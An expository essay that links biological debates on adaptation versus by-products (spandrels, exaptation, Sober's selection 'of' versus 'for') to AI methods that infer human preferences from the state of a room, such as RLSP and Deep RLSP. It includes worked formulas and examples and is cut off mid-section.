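# Inferring purpose from optimized outcomes: telling targets from side effects

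## The problem and its history in biology

Inferring purpose from an optimized outcome means working out what a process was favouring from the results it produced. Biologists do this when they ask what a wing or a shell is for. Some designers of AI systems now want machines to do it with people, so that a household robot could learn what its owner cares about from the state of the house. The difficulty is the same in both fields. A process that favours one thing also produces side effects, and the finished result shows them all together.

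*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a simulated room where a person, Alice, has been walking about for some time. An unbroken vase stands in the middle. Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to knock over the vase. The robot's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), works backwards from the state of the room. Because relatively few ways of moving through the room leave the vase intact, it infers that Alice probably took care to avoid it. The algorithm gives broken vases a negative score, and the robot goes around the vase. But it also gives a small positive score to standing on carpets, even though Alice had shown no liking for them, because the routes to the door she was heading for usually crossed them.

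The carpet score did no damage in that room, and a robot could have many such errors without anyone noticing. Still, it raises the general question of which features of an optimized outcome somebody wanted and which were side effects.

An optimized outcome is a state of the world produced by a process that favours some results over others, such as natural selection or a person pursuing goals. The target is what the process favoured, or what the person wanted for its own sake. A means is something produced or used only because it serves a target. A side effect is a result of pursuing a target that was neither target nor means. Another simulated setting in Shah and colleagues includes all three. Alice has been picking apples, and two now lie in a basket that was empty before. Apples in the basket are her target, carrying an apple is a means, and barer trees are a side effect. RLSP scored apples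 in the basket positively, but it also gave a small positive score to carrying apples and a negative one to apples on trees. Teleology is explanation by purpose, and reading a side effect, a cost or an accident as a target, as RLSP did with the barer trees, is spurious teleology.

### Williams's rule and the two senses of function

Biologists faced this problem long before anyone built such an algorithm. Natural selection spreads heritable traits whose bearers leave more offspring, and over many generations organisms come to look designed. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American evolutionary biologist George C. Williams warned against assuming that selection built every useful feature for its current use. He called a trait an adaptation for a particular result only if the trait had spread because it produced that result, which he called its function. He called anything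 else the trait did, however useful, an effect.

*Foxes in the Show*, an essay on Richard Dawkins's website, retells the example of a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, making each journey easier and faster than the last. The fox benefits, but its paws are not adapted for flattening snow, which is an unavoidable effect of running on it.

In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) discuss an older example from Darwin. The skulls of young mammals have open seams, called sutures, that ease birth and may even be indispensable to it. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too. Darwin concluded that the sutures arose from the laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. Williams would agree, but Walter Bock, another biologist of the 1960s, would call the sutures an adaptation,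 because he applied the term to any feature that now helps its bearer to survive and reproduce, whatever its history. The two agree on the facts about skulls and differ over whether calling a feature an adaptation should depend on what it does now or on why it is there.

Philosophers of biology draw a similar distinction between two senses of the word function. The selected effect of a part is what it did in the past that led selection to favour it. Its causal role is what it contributes now to some capacity of a larger system. Pumping blood is the heart's function in both senses, but the sound of the heartbeat is a harder case. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* points out that the sound has an intricate structure and predicts both heart activity and physical exertion, so an observer might well suppose it plays an important part in how the heart works. The article warns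 that regular, predictive patterns in brain recordings can mislead neuroscientists in the same way. The heartbeat's sound does have a causal role of a kind in a system that includes a doctor with a stethoscope, since causal roles depend on the system one chooses to analyse. One can study causal roles by experiment today, but selected effects lie in the past. Alice's goal does too, and a robot has mostly present facts from which to infer it.

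### The spandrels of San Marco

Thirteen years after Williams's book, Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of ignoring the difference between a trait's present use and the reason it originated. Their first example is the central dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular surface, which the paper calls a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels has a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man who represents a biblical river pours water into the narrowing space. According to the paper, a dome on rounded arches unavoidably leaves four such spaces, and the mosaicists made good use of them, though the design fits so well that a visitor might take it for the cause of the architecture. The spaces also influenced the mosaics of the dome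 itself, which are arranged in quadrants to match the four surfaces below, even though the dome is round.

Gould and Lewontin criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and finding a use for each. They compared it to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who holds that noses were made to carry spectacles. Their main complaint was about evidence. They argued that biologists tended to replace a failed adaptive story with another, and accepted a story once it was plausible.

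Gould and Lewontin's best example is a study of bluebirds by David Barash. Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were out foraging, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males were aggressive towards the dummy and their own mates the first time, and less so each time after that. Barash reasoned that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested instead that by the second visit the male recognized the dummy as a fake. Barash could have tested between these explanations by showing a male the dummy for the first time after laying, but he had not done so. When other biologists repeated the work with a related species, they found no aggression towards mates, and then proposed a new adaptive story to explain both results.

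The temptation to assume a purpose extends beyond the study of birds. The same paper repeats an anecdote from Francis Galton, the Victorian pioneer of fingerprinting, who told the philosopher Herbert Spencer that nobody had yet discovered the origin of the ridges. Spencer replied that one should begin with their purpose, and explained at length that they obviously protected the delicate mouths of the sweat glands. Galton told him that the glands open along the crests of the ridges, where nothing protects them. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues tested this tendency by asking adults to judge purpose-based explanations of natural things. People who had to answer quickly accepted more of the unwarranted explanations, which suggests that assuming a purpose is a habit that reflection normally restrains.

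Gould and Lewontin also set out five classes of alternative explanation. One is chance. Because populations are finite, gene variants spread or vanish partly by luck, a process called genetic drift. Even most beneficial mutations are lost this way. A new mutation with a selective advantage of s has a probability of only about 2s of establishing itself, or 2% for an advantage of 1%. Another possibility is that selection acted on something connected with the feature. In experiments that selected mice for body size alone, brain size changed too, with a slope of 0.35, meaning that a doubling of body size brings a brain about 27% larger. This slope is within the range of 0.2 to 0.4 common among adults of a single warm-blooded species, so the ordinary relation between brain and body size within a species may need no separate adaptive explanation.

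Selection can also occur without improving design, and good design can arise without selection. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread through a population even if food is so scarce that all the extra young die, leaving no individual better adapted. Corals and sponges suit the local currents very well, but often the current itself shaped them as they grew, and genetically identical members of one colony take different forms in different places. In other cases selection produces an adaptation that could have been reached in several ways. The land snail *Cerion* develops a white, thick, squat shell on windy coasts by any of twelve combinations of growth patterns, and which one a population has depends on its history. The remaining cases are spandrels, parts that exist for other reasons and later acquire a use. For example, even if blushing turns out to be an adaptation, that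 will not explain why blood is red.

Similar cases occur in a room, where some features don't reflect what the occupants prefer. A cup may be where it is by accident, and a carpet wears out because people cross it to reach the door. A family that keeps its keys in a bowl may not prefer the bowl to hooks.

*The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* recounts objections to the opening example itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the builders could have supported the dome on brackets, or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners of the square. If so, they did not have to use the triangular surfaces, and may have preferred them for the sake of the mosaics. Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, replied that brackets and squinches would have served only for much smaller domes. But he also disagreed with the biologists. The surfaces, properly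 called pendentives, transmit the dome's load to its supports, and heavy masonry behind them stops the dome from pushing those supports outwards. True spandrels, the triangles left over when an arch stands in a rectangular frame, have no such structural function.

On Mark's account, then, the pendentives are a means of holding up the dome, and calling them a by-product was a mistake. The biological argument does not depend on this, because the example was meant to show that the evangelists are not needed to explain why the surfaces exist. Still, two very able critics of careless inferences about purpose misclassified a feature because they did not know enough about how domes stand up. Anyone who infers purpose from a room's contents without knowing how they work can make the same mistake.

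### Exaptation

Biologists had a name, adaptation, for useful features that selection built for their present use, but no name for other useful features. In 1982 Gould and Vrba proposed the term exaptation for a feature that now enhances fitness but arose for some other use, or for no use at all. They called the use of an adaptation its function and the use of an exaptation its effect. In their scheme, the sutures of the mammalian skull are an exaptation for birth.

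Gould and Vrba's longest example is the feather. They told its history as a common hypothesis, without asserting that it was true. According to this hypothesis, feathers first spread because they kept an animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and the enlarged arms later made flight possible. Today the black heron of Africa also spreads its wings over shallow water and can see fish in their shade. At each stage selection modified features that had served an earlier use, so the same wing has both adaptations and exaptations. Gould and Vrba admitted that a trait's history is harder to establish than its present use, but they thought it could be done. For example, a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers did not begin as an adaptation for flight. Fossil hunters have since found many feathered dinosaurs that could not fly.

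Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, object that the term gives too much weight to first origins. Selection keeps acting on a trait after it appears, so the later use of feathers in flight matters as much as their earlier use in keeping warm when explaining why there are so many feathers in the world. This seems right, and it means that the question "what is it for?" needs to specify a time. A spare room that began as a nursery and has been an office for ten years has had two purposes, and both have probably shaped its present state.

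### Looking for adaptation first

Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, accepted much of the criticism but rejected its conclusion. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), he agreed that it is absurd to break an organism into ever smaller pieces and demand a use for each. He also agreed that selection does not produce perfection, and quoted François Jacob's remark that it works like a tinkerer, not an engineer. But he thought biologists should still try to explain a feature by selection first, and turn to chance only when every such attempt has failed. He argued that they can almost never prove that a feature arose by chance, but can make selection probable by showing that it would favour the feature. Trying a second hypothesis after the first has failed is ordinary practice in every science. The method also has a good record. William Harvey took a major step towards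 discovering the circulation of the blood when he asked why veins have valves, and physiologists might still not know what the thymus and the spleen do if nobody had assumed that they do something.

The record is the stronger part of this defence. The argument about proof has a gap, because showing that selection would favour a feature shows only that the feature is useful, and mammalian sutures are useful in birth without being an adaptation for it. It is also possible to show that a feature is a by-product. *Consciousness at sea* summarizes the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that a by-product explanation must trace the developmental mechanism tying the by-product to the trait under selection. This may demand more evidence than an adaptive explanation does, so she holds that a by-product explanation cannot be accepted by default when others fail. Her point counts equally against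 Mayr, who left such explanations until last, and against critics who offer them without evidence.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a mathematical model in which the large human brain evolves as a by-product of selection for the number of mature ovarian follicles. In the later part of the simulated history, the total effect of selection on brain size is typically slightly negative. The model shows that an organ that is so conspicuous and uses so much energy could grow without selection favouring it, though it cannot show that our ancestors' brains grew for this reason.

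Mayr also argued that all the alternatives on the spandrels list ultimately rest on natural selection. This is true of several of them, but it does not settle what selection favoured. The philosopher Elliott Sober supplied the missing distinction in 1984, using his young son's toy as an example; the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes the passage. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs with holes, which are very large in the top disc and smaller in each disc below. Shaking the cylinder sorts the balls by size, with the smallest falling to the bottom. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour, so the black ones end up at the bottom and the pink ones on the next level.

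There is selection of black balls here, because black balls reach the bottom, but selection for small size, because size determines which holes a ball can pass through. A small ball painted pink would still fall to the bottom. *From Toys to Games* gives the biological counterpart: two traits may evolve in parallel because the same genes affect both, although only one of them affects survival and reproduction. Alice's carpets are like the colour of the balls. Her habits selected routes that had carpet, but selected them for reaching the door. A person who saw only the sorted balls, and not the holes, could not tell whether the balls had been sorted by size or by colour.

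### Three kinds of adaptationism

The quarrel came partly from confusion about what adaptationists were claiming. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith (2001) separated three positions. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is powerful, ubiquitous and subject to few constraints, so one can largely predict what evolves from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that apparent design is the central question of biology and that selection is the main answer to it, which could be true even if selection were rare. Methodological adaptationism is only the advice to look for good design first, because that is an efficient way to do research.

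None of these views implies another. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Dawkins holds the explanatory view without the empirical one. Even if selection accounted for just 1% of genetic change at the molecular level, Dawkins could answer that this is the 1% that matters. Williams may have had a high opinion of selection but refused to assume it in any particular case. Only the empirical claim can be tested directly. Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack have proposed testing it by checking, trait by trait, how well models that contain only selection predict what biologists observe.

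In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Rose Novick grants that the positions are logically independent but argues that, in practice, the case for the empirical and methodological views relies on a prior conviction that adaptation is the question that matters. Whether selection explains a trait depends on which alternatives the trait is compared with. Selection may explain why a trait spread instead of the variants that competed with it, without explaining why it spread instead of variants that development could never produce. Likewise, Alice's preferences may explain why the vase in a room is whole rather than broken, but they do not explain why it isn't made of steel if the shop sold no steel vases.

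The distinction between empirical and methodological adaptationism is useful for machines that infer people's preferences from the state of a room. Shah and colleagues start from the premise that a state in which people have been acting is already optimized for what they want. This is a good first guess about where to look for preferences. As a claim about every feature of the room, it would be empirical adaptationism, and it would need evidence.

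The biological dispute has mostly subsided. It began before its most famous paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces it to the nineteenth century. Opinions of that paper still differ. Queller (1995) called it a manifesto and "a rhetorical masterpiece" whose arguments other biologists had already answered. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins, in *Adaptationism*, judge that neither side won. Most evolutionary biologists still give selection a privileged place, though no longer the only one, and they have absorbed much of the criticism into their methods. Geneticists, for instance, now use statistics to test DNA for signs of selection, which would make little sense if they assumed selection everywhere.

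### Where selection and intention differ

The basic structure of this problem carries over from biology to people. Selection and human effort both favour some results over others, and both work with materials that have properties of their own, so a favoured feature brings others with it. Both also put old parts to new uses, and in both cases different histories can end in the same state.

Natural selection also differs from human planning. Selection has no foresight, and Mayr insists that an adaptation is a product of the past, whatever its potential for the future. People plan ahead, so a ladder against a wall may be there for a job that nobody has started. They can also foresee a side effect, and may accept, dislike or welcome it. Selection needs variation to work on, whereas a person can care about something that her behaviour has never put at risk. In one of Shah and colleagues' test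 rooms, the vase stands far from any route that Alice would have taken. RLSP therefore gives it a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks it on the way to the door.

A less obvious difference is that biologists already know the measure of success in natural selection, which is reproductive success, and have to work out which effect of a trait contributed to it. Alice's observer doesn't know what measure she used, and the whole task is to find it. The observer also has only one room to study, whereas biologists can often compare many species.

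Unlike natural selection, Alice can answer questions, and a single answer about carpets would correct RLSP's error. Such answers are evidence but not proof, because people forget their reasons and sometimes invent better ones. But an observer who ignores those reasons can do worse. Gould and Lewontin discuss a theory that Aztec human sacrifice was a response to a shortage of meat, and that the myths and rituals the Aztecs gave as their reasons were an unconscious rationalization. This explanation replaced the Aztecs' stated reasons with a side effect, and many experts doubted that there was a shortage of protein in the first place.

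## How an algorithm infers goals from the state of the world

RLSP belongs to a family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule that scores states of the world, and a machine learns by trial and error to reach high scores. The rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but far from obvious for cleaning a table. IRL instead starts from what somebody did and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and show that economists had independently developed much the same mathematics to estimate people's preferences from their choices.

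A machine could copy the behaviour instead, but a reward function also covers situations nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists cannot predict the effect of a lower tax from past sales alone. Economists who had estimated what Danish car owners want could simulate it. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

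People do not always choose what is best for them, so IRL also needs a model of their mistakes. The usual one treats a person as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in this form, where r(c) is the reward of option c:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every available option c′

Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and the person's chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Suppose there are two routes to a door and one is better by a single unit of reward. If β is 0, the person picks at random. She takes the better route 73% of the time if β is 1 and about 95% of the time if β is 3. Small mistakes are more common than large ones. If the routes differ by only a tenth of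 a unit and β is 1, she takes the better one 52% of the time.

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person gets, on average, within some fixed margin of the best available reward and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. This is a sensible default for an observer who knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but it fits badly if the person always forgets the same thing.

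They also point out that a state of the world can count as a choice. If shoes stand in a neat row by the entrance, somebody put effort into lining them up instead of leaving them in a heap. But the observer has to guess what the other options were. A robot that thinks the shoes could have gone in the cupboard, when the cupboard was locked, will read too much into finding them on the floor.

### Reward Learning by Simulating the Past

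Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in 2019. They begin with features, the properties of a state that the reward function can refer to. In the room with the vase, these are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Here f₁(s) is the value of the first feature in state s, and θ₁ is how much Alice cares about it. A weight of −5 on broken vases would mean that each broken vase lowers her reward by 5 at every step. The algorithm is given the features and has to find the weights, together called θ.

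The next ingredient is Alice's behaviour. At each step she picks an action a with probability

P(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

This is the noisily rational model again. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then choosing actions in the same noisy way until the last step. The model has no separate β because doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β would.

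Given some weights, one can now calculate how probable any complete past is, meaning a starting state and every action and state that followed:

p(past | θ) = p(start) × Π P(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action)

The formula multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability, at each step, that Alice acted as she did and that the world responded as it did. The last factor is the dynamics, a model of how the world changes with and without her.

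If the robot had watched Alice, it could choose the weights that made her actual path most probable, and this would be ordinary IRL. But it has seen only the state in which she left the room, s₀. So RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over every past of T steps that ends in s₀

It then searches for the weights that maximize this total, adjusted for a prior that favours weights near zero. The horizon, T, is how long Alice is assumed to have been acting.

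A much smaller case shows where the information comes from. Suppose that a person who is indifferent to a vase breaks it with probability 0.1 at each step, and one who cares about it never does. After T steps the vase is still whole with probability 0.9ᵀ in the first case and 1 in the second. If the two kinds of person were equally likely to begin with, then on finding the vase intact

P(she cares | intact) = 1 / (1 + 0.9ᵀ)

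After 2 steps, 0.9ᵀ is 0.81 and the probability that she cares about the vase is about 0.55, barely above the initial 0.5. After 20 steps, 0.9ᵀ is 0.12 and the probability is 0.89. The vase looks the same in both cases, but after 20 steps she has had more chances to break it. The result also depends heavily on the risk at each step. If someone who didn't care had a 0.01 chance of breaking the vase at each step instead of 0.1, even 20 steps would raise the probability to only 0.55.

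*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the general principle in terms of effort. An intact vase is evidence of people's preferences because keeping it whole takes care, but dust on the vase is evidence of very little because it gathers under nearly all reward functions. The robot needs to know the environment's dynamics to tell these two cases apart.

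### Finding the weights

There are far too many possible sets of weights to try them all, so RLSP uses gradient ascent. It starts with some weights, works out which small change would most increase the probability of s₀, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change is the gradient:

gradient for s₀ = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × (gradient for that past)

This is an average over the pasts that end in s₀, in which each past counts in proportion to its probability given s₀ and the current weights. In a world without chance events, the gradient for a single past is the features that occurred along it minus the features expected if Alice started from the same place with the current weights. If the weights predict more broken vases than the past contains, the weight on broken vases goes down.

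Suppose Alice chooses once between two equally long routes, one through a vase and one around it. If the weight on broken vases is 0, she would be expected to break the vase half the time. She leaves it intact, so the gradient is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the weight falls. Without a prior, the weight would keep falling forever, because a lower weight always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it settles at about −0.40. If she passes 20 such vases and breaks none, it settles at about −2.13.

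Even in a small room, there are too many possible pasts to list, since five possible actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by using dynamic programming. The algorithm moves forward one step at a time and keeps only the running totals it needs for each state, so all the pasts that meet in the same state share the later computation. It still has to go through every state at every step, which is possible in a grid of a few dozen squares but not in a real house. Shah and colleagues also tried drawing random samples of weights, which gives a range of plausible weights rather than RLSP's single best guess, but this was slower and noisier.

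### What the first experiments showed

A robot that followed only the inferred reward would usually do nothing, because the state it finds is already about as good as that reward allows. In his later dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias" and argues that the method is best suited to learning what a robot should leave alone. So in the experiments, Shah and colleagues also gave the robot an incomplete instruction and added the reward for following it to the inferred reward.

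"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compared a robot using RLSP with three others. The first only followed the instruction. The second was also penalised for any change in the features from their initial values. The third used relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

In the room with the vase, only the robot with the bare instruction broke the vase. Both penalties worked as well as RLSP, so this test shows that the inference is sound but not that it is necessary. A better test adds a toy train that runs round a track in the same room and breaks if anyone steps on it. The robot penalized for every change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put a negative weight on broken trains but no weight on the train's position, since the train would have been somewhere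 on the track whatever Alice wanted. The robot with the relative reachability penalty also left the train intact, because nobody could have undone the damage.

In one room, the robot had no instruction and saw only Alice's two apples in the basket. Only RLSP picked apples, even though some of its weights were wrong; the other methods had no basis for doing so. In another room, a train needed a fresh battery to keep running, but the instruction did not mention this. Both penalties counted using up a battery as damage, so under them the robot let the train stop. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice had been supplying batteries, and it delivered the next one.

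These results show that a single state can reveal both what to avoid and what to do. They do not show how often this would happen in practice, because Shah and colleagues designed the rooms, chose the right features and gave the algorithm a perfect model of the dynamics. For example, the algorithm's success with the train depends on knowing exactly how trains move.

In the first experiments the robot knew where Alice had started and how long she had been there, which it would seldom know in practice. When Shah and colleagues instead made every starting state equally likely, RLSP generally did about as well. The penalty on broken vases shrank because Alice would never have come near the vase from many starting points, and the weight on apples in the basket shrank because one or two of them might have been there already. Two other results improved because RLSP no longer relied so heavily on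 the few routes that fitted the known starting point. The mistaken reward for carpets almost disappeared, since many of the newly possible routes did not cross them. The robot also now avoided breaking the vase far from Alice's usual route, since she might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through that vase.

The horizon mattered more. If RLSP assumes that Alice has taken only one or two steps, her actions could have served almost any purpose, and it learns little. If it assumes too many steps, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care, but it makes mistakes about tasks. For example, it infers that someone who collected two apples in 100 steps cannot have wanted apples very much. The battery room was worse, because the train was still running, which was only possible if Alice had waited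 until the 98th step to put the battery in, and no sensible reward function explains that. In these small rooms, the robot at worst did about as well as with the bare instruction. Shah and colleagues were less sure the harm would be so limited in real life, where people carry out long plans and an observer may see only part of one.

### Simulating the past backwards

*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to enumerate states with an algorithm called Deep RLSP. The algorithm samples possible pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state. One neural network predicts the person's most recent action, another predicts the state before that action, and the two alternate until they have produced a plausible history. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that history, using its current estimate of the person's reward,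 and compares the two runs. If the vase is whole in the observed state, it is whole throughout the backward run. If the current estimate is that the person likes breaking vases, the vase gets broken in the forward run, and the algorithm adjusts the reward weights until the two runs agree.

Deep RLSP also learns its own features by training a network to compress states into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct them. Lindner and colleagues did not let it learn the whole reward function freely, because a single state is too little evidence to rule out absurd reward functions, such as one that rewards only that exact state.

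The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots: a pole to balance, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. They first trained each robot on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 states from its behaviour. The half-cheetah fully trained to run forwards scored 13,236. Deep RLSP averaged 4,591 from one state, about a third of that score, and 6,917 from ten, about half. From one state of a half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance too, though the robot sometimes fell over. It needed 50 states to match jumping closely. A single state from the middle of a jump shows little about how the jump began, but a robot on one leg with its joints nearly still is almost certainly balancing.

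A much cruder method ignores the past and rewards the robot for resembling the observed states, which treats every feature of those states as a target. At running backwards it scored 12,443 from one state, against 5,730 for Deep RLSP and 13,361 for the fully trained robot. It failed almost completely on the pole, failed in several of the 2019 rooms, and produced nothing like balancing or jumping on the half-cheetah. So for some behaviour, almost every feature of a state is part of the target, and reconstructing the past only adds error. The inference depends on that reconstruction when many of the features are not part of the target.

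Deep RLSP no longer needs an exact horizon, but it needs a simulator of the world, a complete view of its state and the assumption that one person shaped it. The networks that infer earlier states from later ones were hard to train, and their errors accumulated, so the inferred histories went back no more than about ten steps. Lindner and colleagues also mention a limit that better networks would not remove. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, an algorithm cannot tell from the room how clean he would like it to be.

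### Seeing someone partway

All these methods take the observed state to be the end of what the person was doing. A half-packed suitcase would then count as a finished result. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, drop this assumption. They wanted to explain how people can look at a still picture and tell what somebody in it is trying to do. Their model assumes that the person is on the way to one goal g from an unknown starting point, and that the picture, x, was equally likely to catch any moment of the journey:

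p(g | x) ∝ p(g) × Σ p(path | g) / (length of path), over all paths to g that pass through x

A goal is probable if it was probable beforehand and if sensible journeys towards it pass through the place where we see the person. We divide by the journey's length because a picture of a ten-step journey is four times as likely to show a given step as a picture of a forty-step one. The sum includes journeys of every length, so we don't have to choose a time horizon.

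An earlier model of the same kind simulated whole journeys and discarded those that missed the observed spot. It needed more than 300,000 samples for each goal in a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues instead trace paths backwards from the observed spot, much as computer graphics traces light from the camera back to the lamp, and get comparable answers with 10 samples. They checked the model against the judgements of 200 people. In one task, a fire alarm had interrupted somebody spelling a word with lettered blocks, and participants had to say what the word was and which blocks the person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with theirs, which is good evidence about how people interpret such scenes, though people and the model may make the same mistakes. Ten samples worked less well for the blocks than for the grid. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the model's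 own answer from 1,000 samples) to 1 (no agreement), the average error was 0.36 for the blocks and 0.03 for the simplest grid.

The model assumes that the observer can list every possible goal and that the person has just one. This suits a walker heading for a gem, but the model cannot represent a walker who would also prefer not to break anything on the way, which is the kind of preference RLSP was built to find.

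### Learning from where things are kept

Most recent work on household robots takes a different approach. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a range of systems that learn how people organise their belongings from past and present arrangements of objects, without simulating how the objects got there. *RoboTidy* (2025), for example, uses one AI model to list which objects are in which containers and a language model to turn the list into sorting rules, which it then applies to new objects. This method takes little computation and requires no input from the owner. But it would treat a scarf that somebody dropped into the toy box as an example of how scarves should be stored.

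Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected data that such systems had lacked. They asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictures of places such as pantries, fridges and cabinets, six times each. These people were less consistent than the invented users in earlier tests. On a set of identical shelves, they tended to care about which objects stood together and much less about which shelf they stood on, so all the mugs might be on the left shelf in one arrangement and the right shelf in another. A robot that saw only one of these arrangements could easily mistake the choice of shelf for part of the preference. Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, which uses a language model, compares several arrangements and records every place the person seems to accept for each object.

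Collin and Ayub (2026) point out in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* that most of these systems also assume everything in the room is where it should be. Their own system can leave an object unplaced, and they tested it on scenes where they had deliberately misplaced some objects. With two of ten objects misplaced, its accuracy fell only from 0.359 to 0.354. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the past arrangements from which the system had learned the person's habits contained no such errors, and a language model had invented the people and their habits. On the real arrangements from Ramachandruni and Chernova's study, the system put 61% of objects where the person had put them, compared with 59% or less for its rivals.

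None of this explains why people keep things where they do. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, propose four reasons. Spatial practicality means putting things where they fit the room, and habitual convenience means keeping what one uses often within reach. Semantic coherence means keeping together things that one uses together, and commonsense appropriateness means putting things where most people would look for them. Each reason has a score between 0 and 1, and the value of an arrangement is a weighted sum,

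R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

This has the same form as the reward in RLSP, except that the features are now possible reasons for an arrangement. For example, the convenience score is 1 minus the average squared difference between how often a person uses each object and how easy its place is to reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A mug in constant use (1.0) on an easily reached shelf (0.8) has a squared difference of only 0.04, while a fondue set used once a year (0.1) has one of 0.49 on the same shelf.

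Fashae and colleagues asked 63 people to arrange a kitchen and a living room on a screen and then rate statements about their reasons, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". People who gave higher ratings to spatial practicality, semantic coherence or convenience tended to be more satisfied with the result. A rating one standard deviation higher went with roughly triple the odds of a higher level of satisfaction for the first two reasons, and nearly double for convenience. The effect of common sense was smaller and could have been chance. On average, two participants' arrangements shared only about 27% of the placements that either had made. When a planning program arranged the objects using the weights that four participants had given the reasons, its placements matched theirs in 40% to 90% of cases. It did worst for a person who had weighted all four reasons equally.

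Fashae and colleagues took the weights from the questionnaires rather than inferring them from the arrangements. The study therefore shows that the four reasons are useful for describing preferences, but leaves open whether a robot could infer those preferences from a kitchen without asking the user. The scores still depend on the arrangements. Spatial practicality measures how far each object is from its preferred place, and the program took the preferred places from where participants had put things in an earlier task, assuming that they had put them where they wanted them.

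## Which side effects get mistaken for targets

RLSP rewarded carpets and penalized apples on trees, but it gave no weight to the position of the toy train. Although Alice had no preferences about any of these, RLSP inferred preferences about the first two. The calculation that sets the weights explains the difference, and an observer can use it to predict such errors.

### A rule for predicting the error

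Suppose the search begins with every weight at zero, which describes an Alice who wanders aimlessly. In a world without chance events, the first change in a feature's weight is then proportional to

(average amount of the feature in aimless pasts that happen to end in s₀) − (average amount in all aimless pasts from the same start)

Suppose Alice is on a carpet for 5 of 20 steps in the pasts that end at the door, and for 3 of 20 across all aimless wandering. The difference is +2, so the carpet weight rises. The door weight also rises, which makes the simulated Alice head for the door more often. She then crosses more carpet, so the difference shrinks. Whether the carpet weight falls back to zero depends on what else the observer has seen.

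In a case with only two weights, one for the door and one for carpet, Alice chooses between a carpeted route to the door and a bare route that leads nowhere in particular, and she takes the carpeted one. Because the door and the carpet occur together, an observer can't tell from this choice which one she wanted. Under the same normal prior as before (mean 0, standard deviation 1), each gets a weight of about 0.34. Next she chooses between two equally long routes to the door, only one of them carpeted, and takes the bare one. The weight on the door rises to 0.41 and the weight on carpet drops to −0.07. If she had taken the carpeted route, the carpet weight would have risen to 0.63, so the observer needs several such choices to average out chance.

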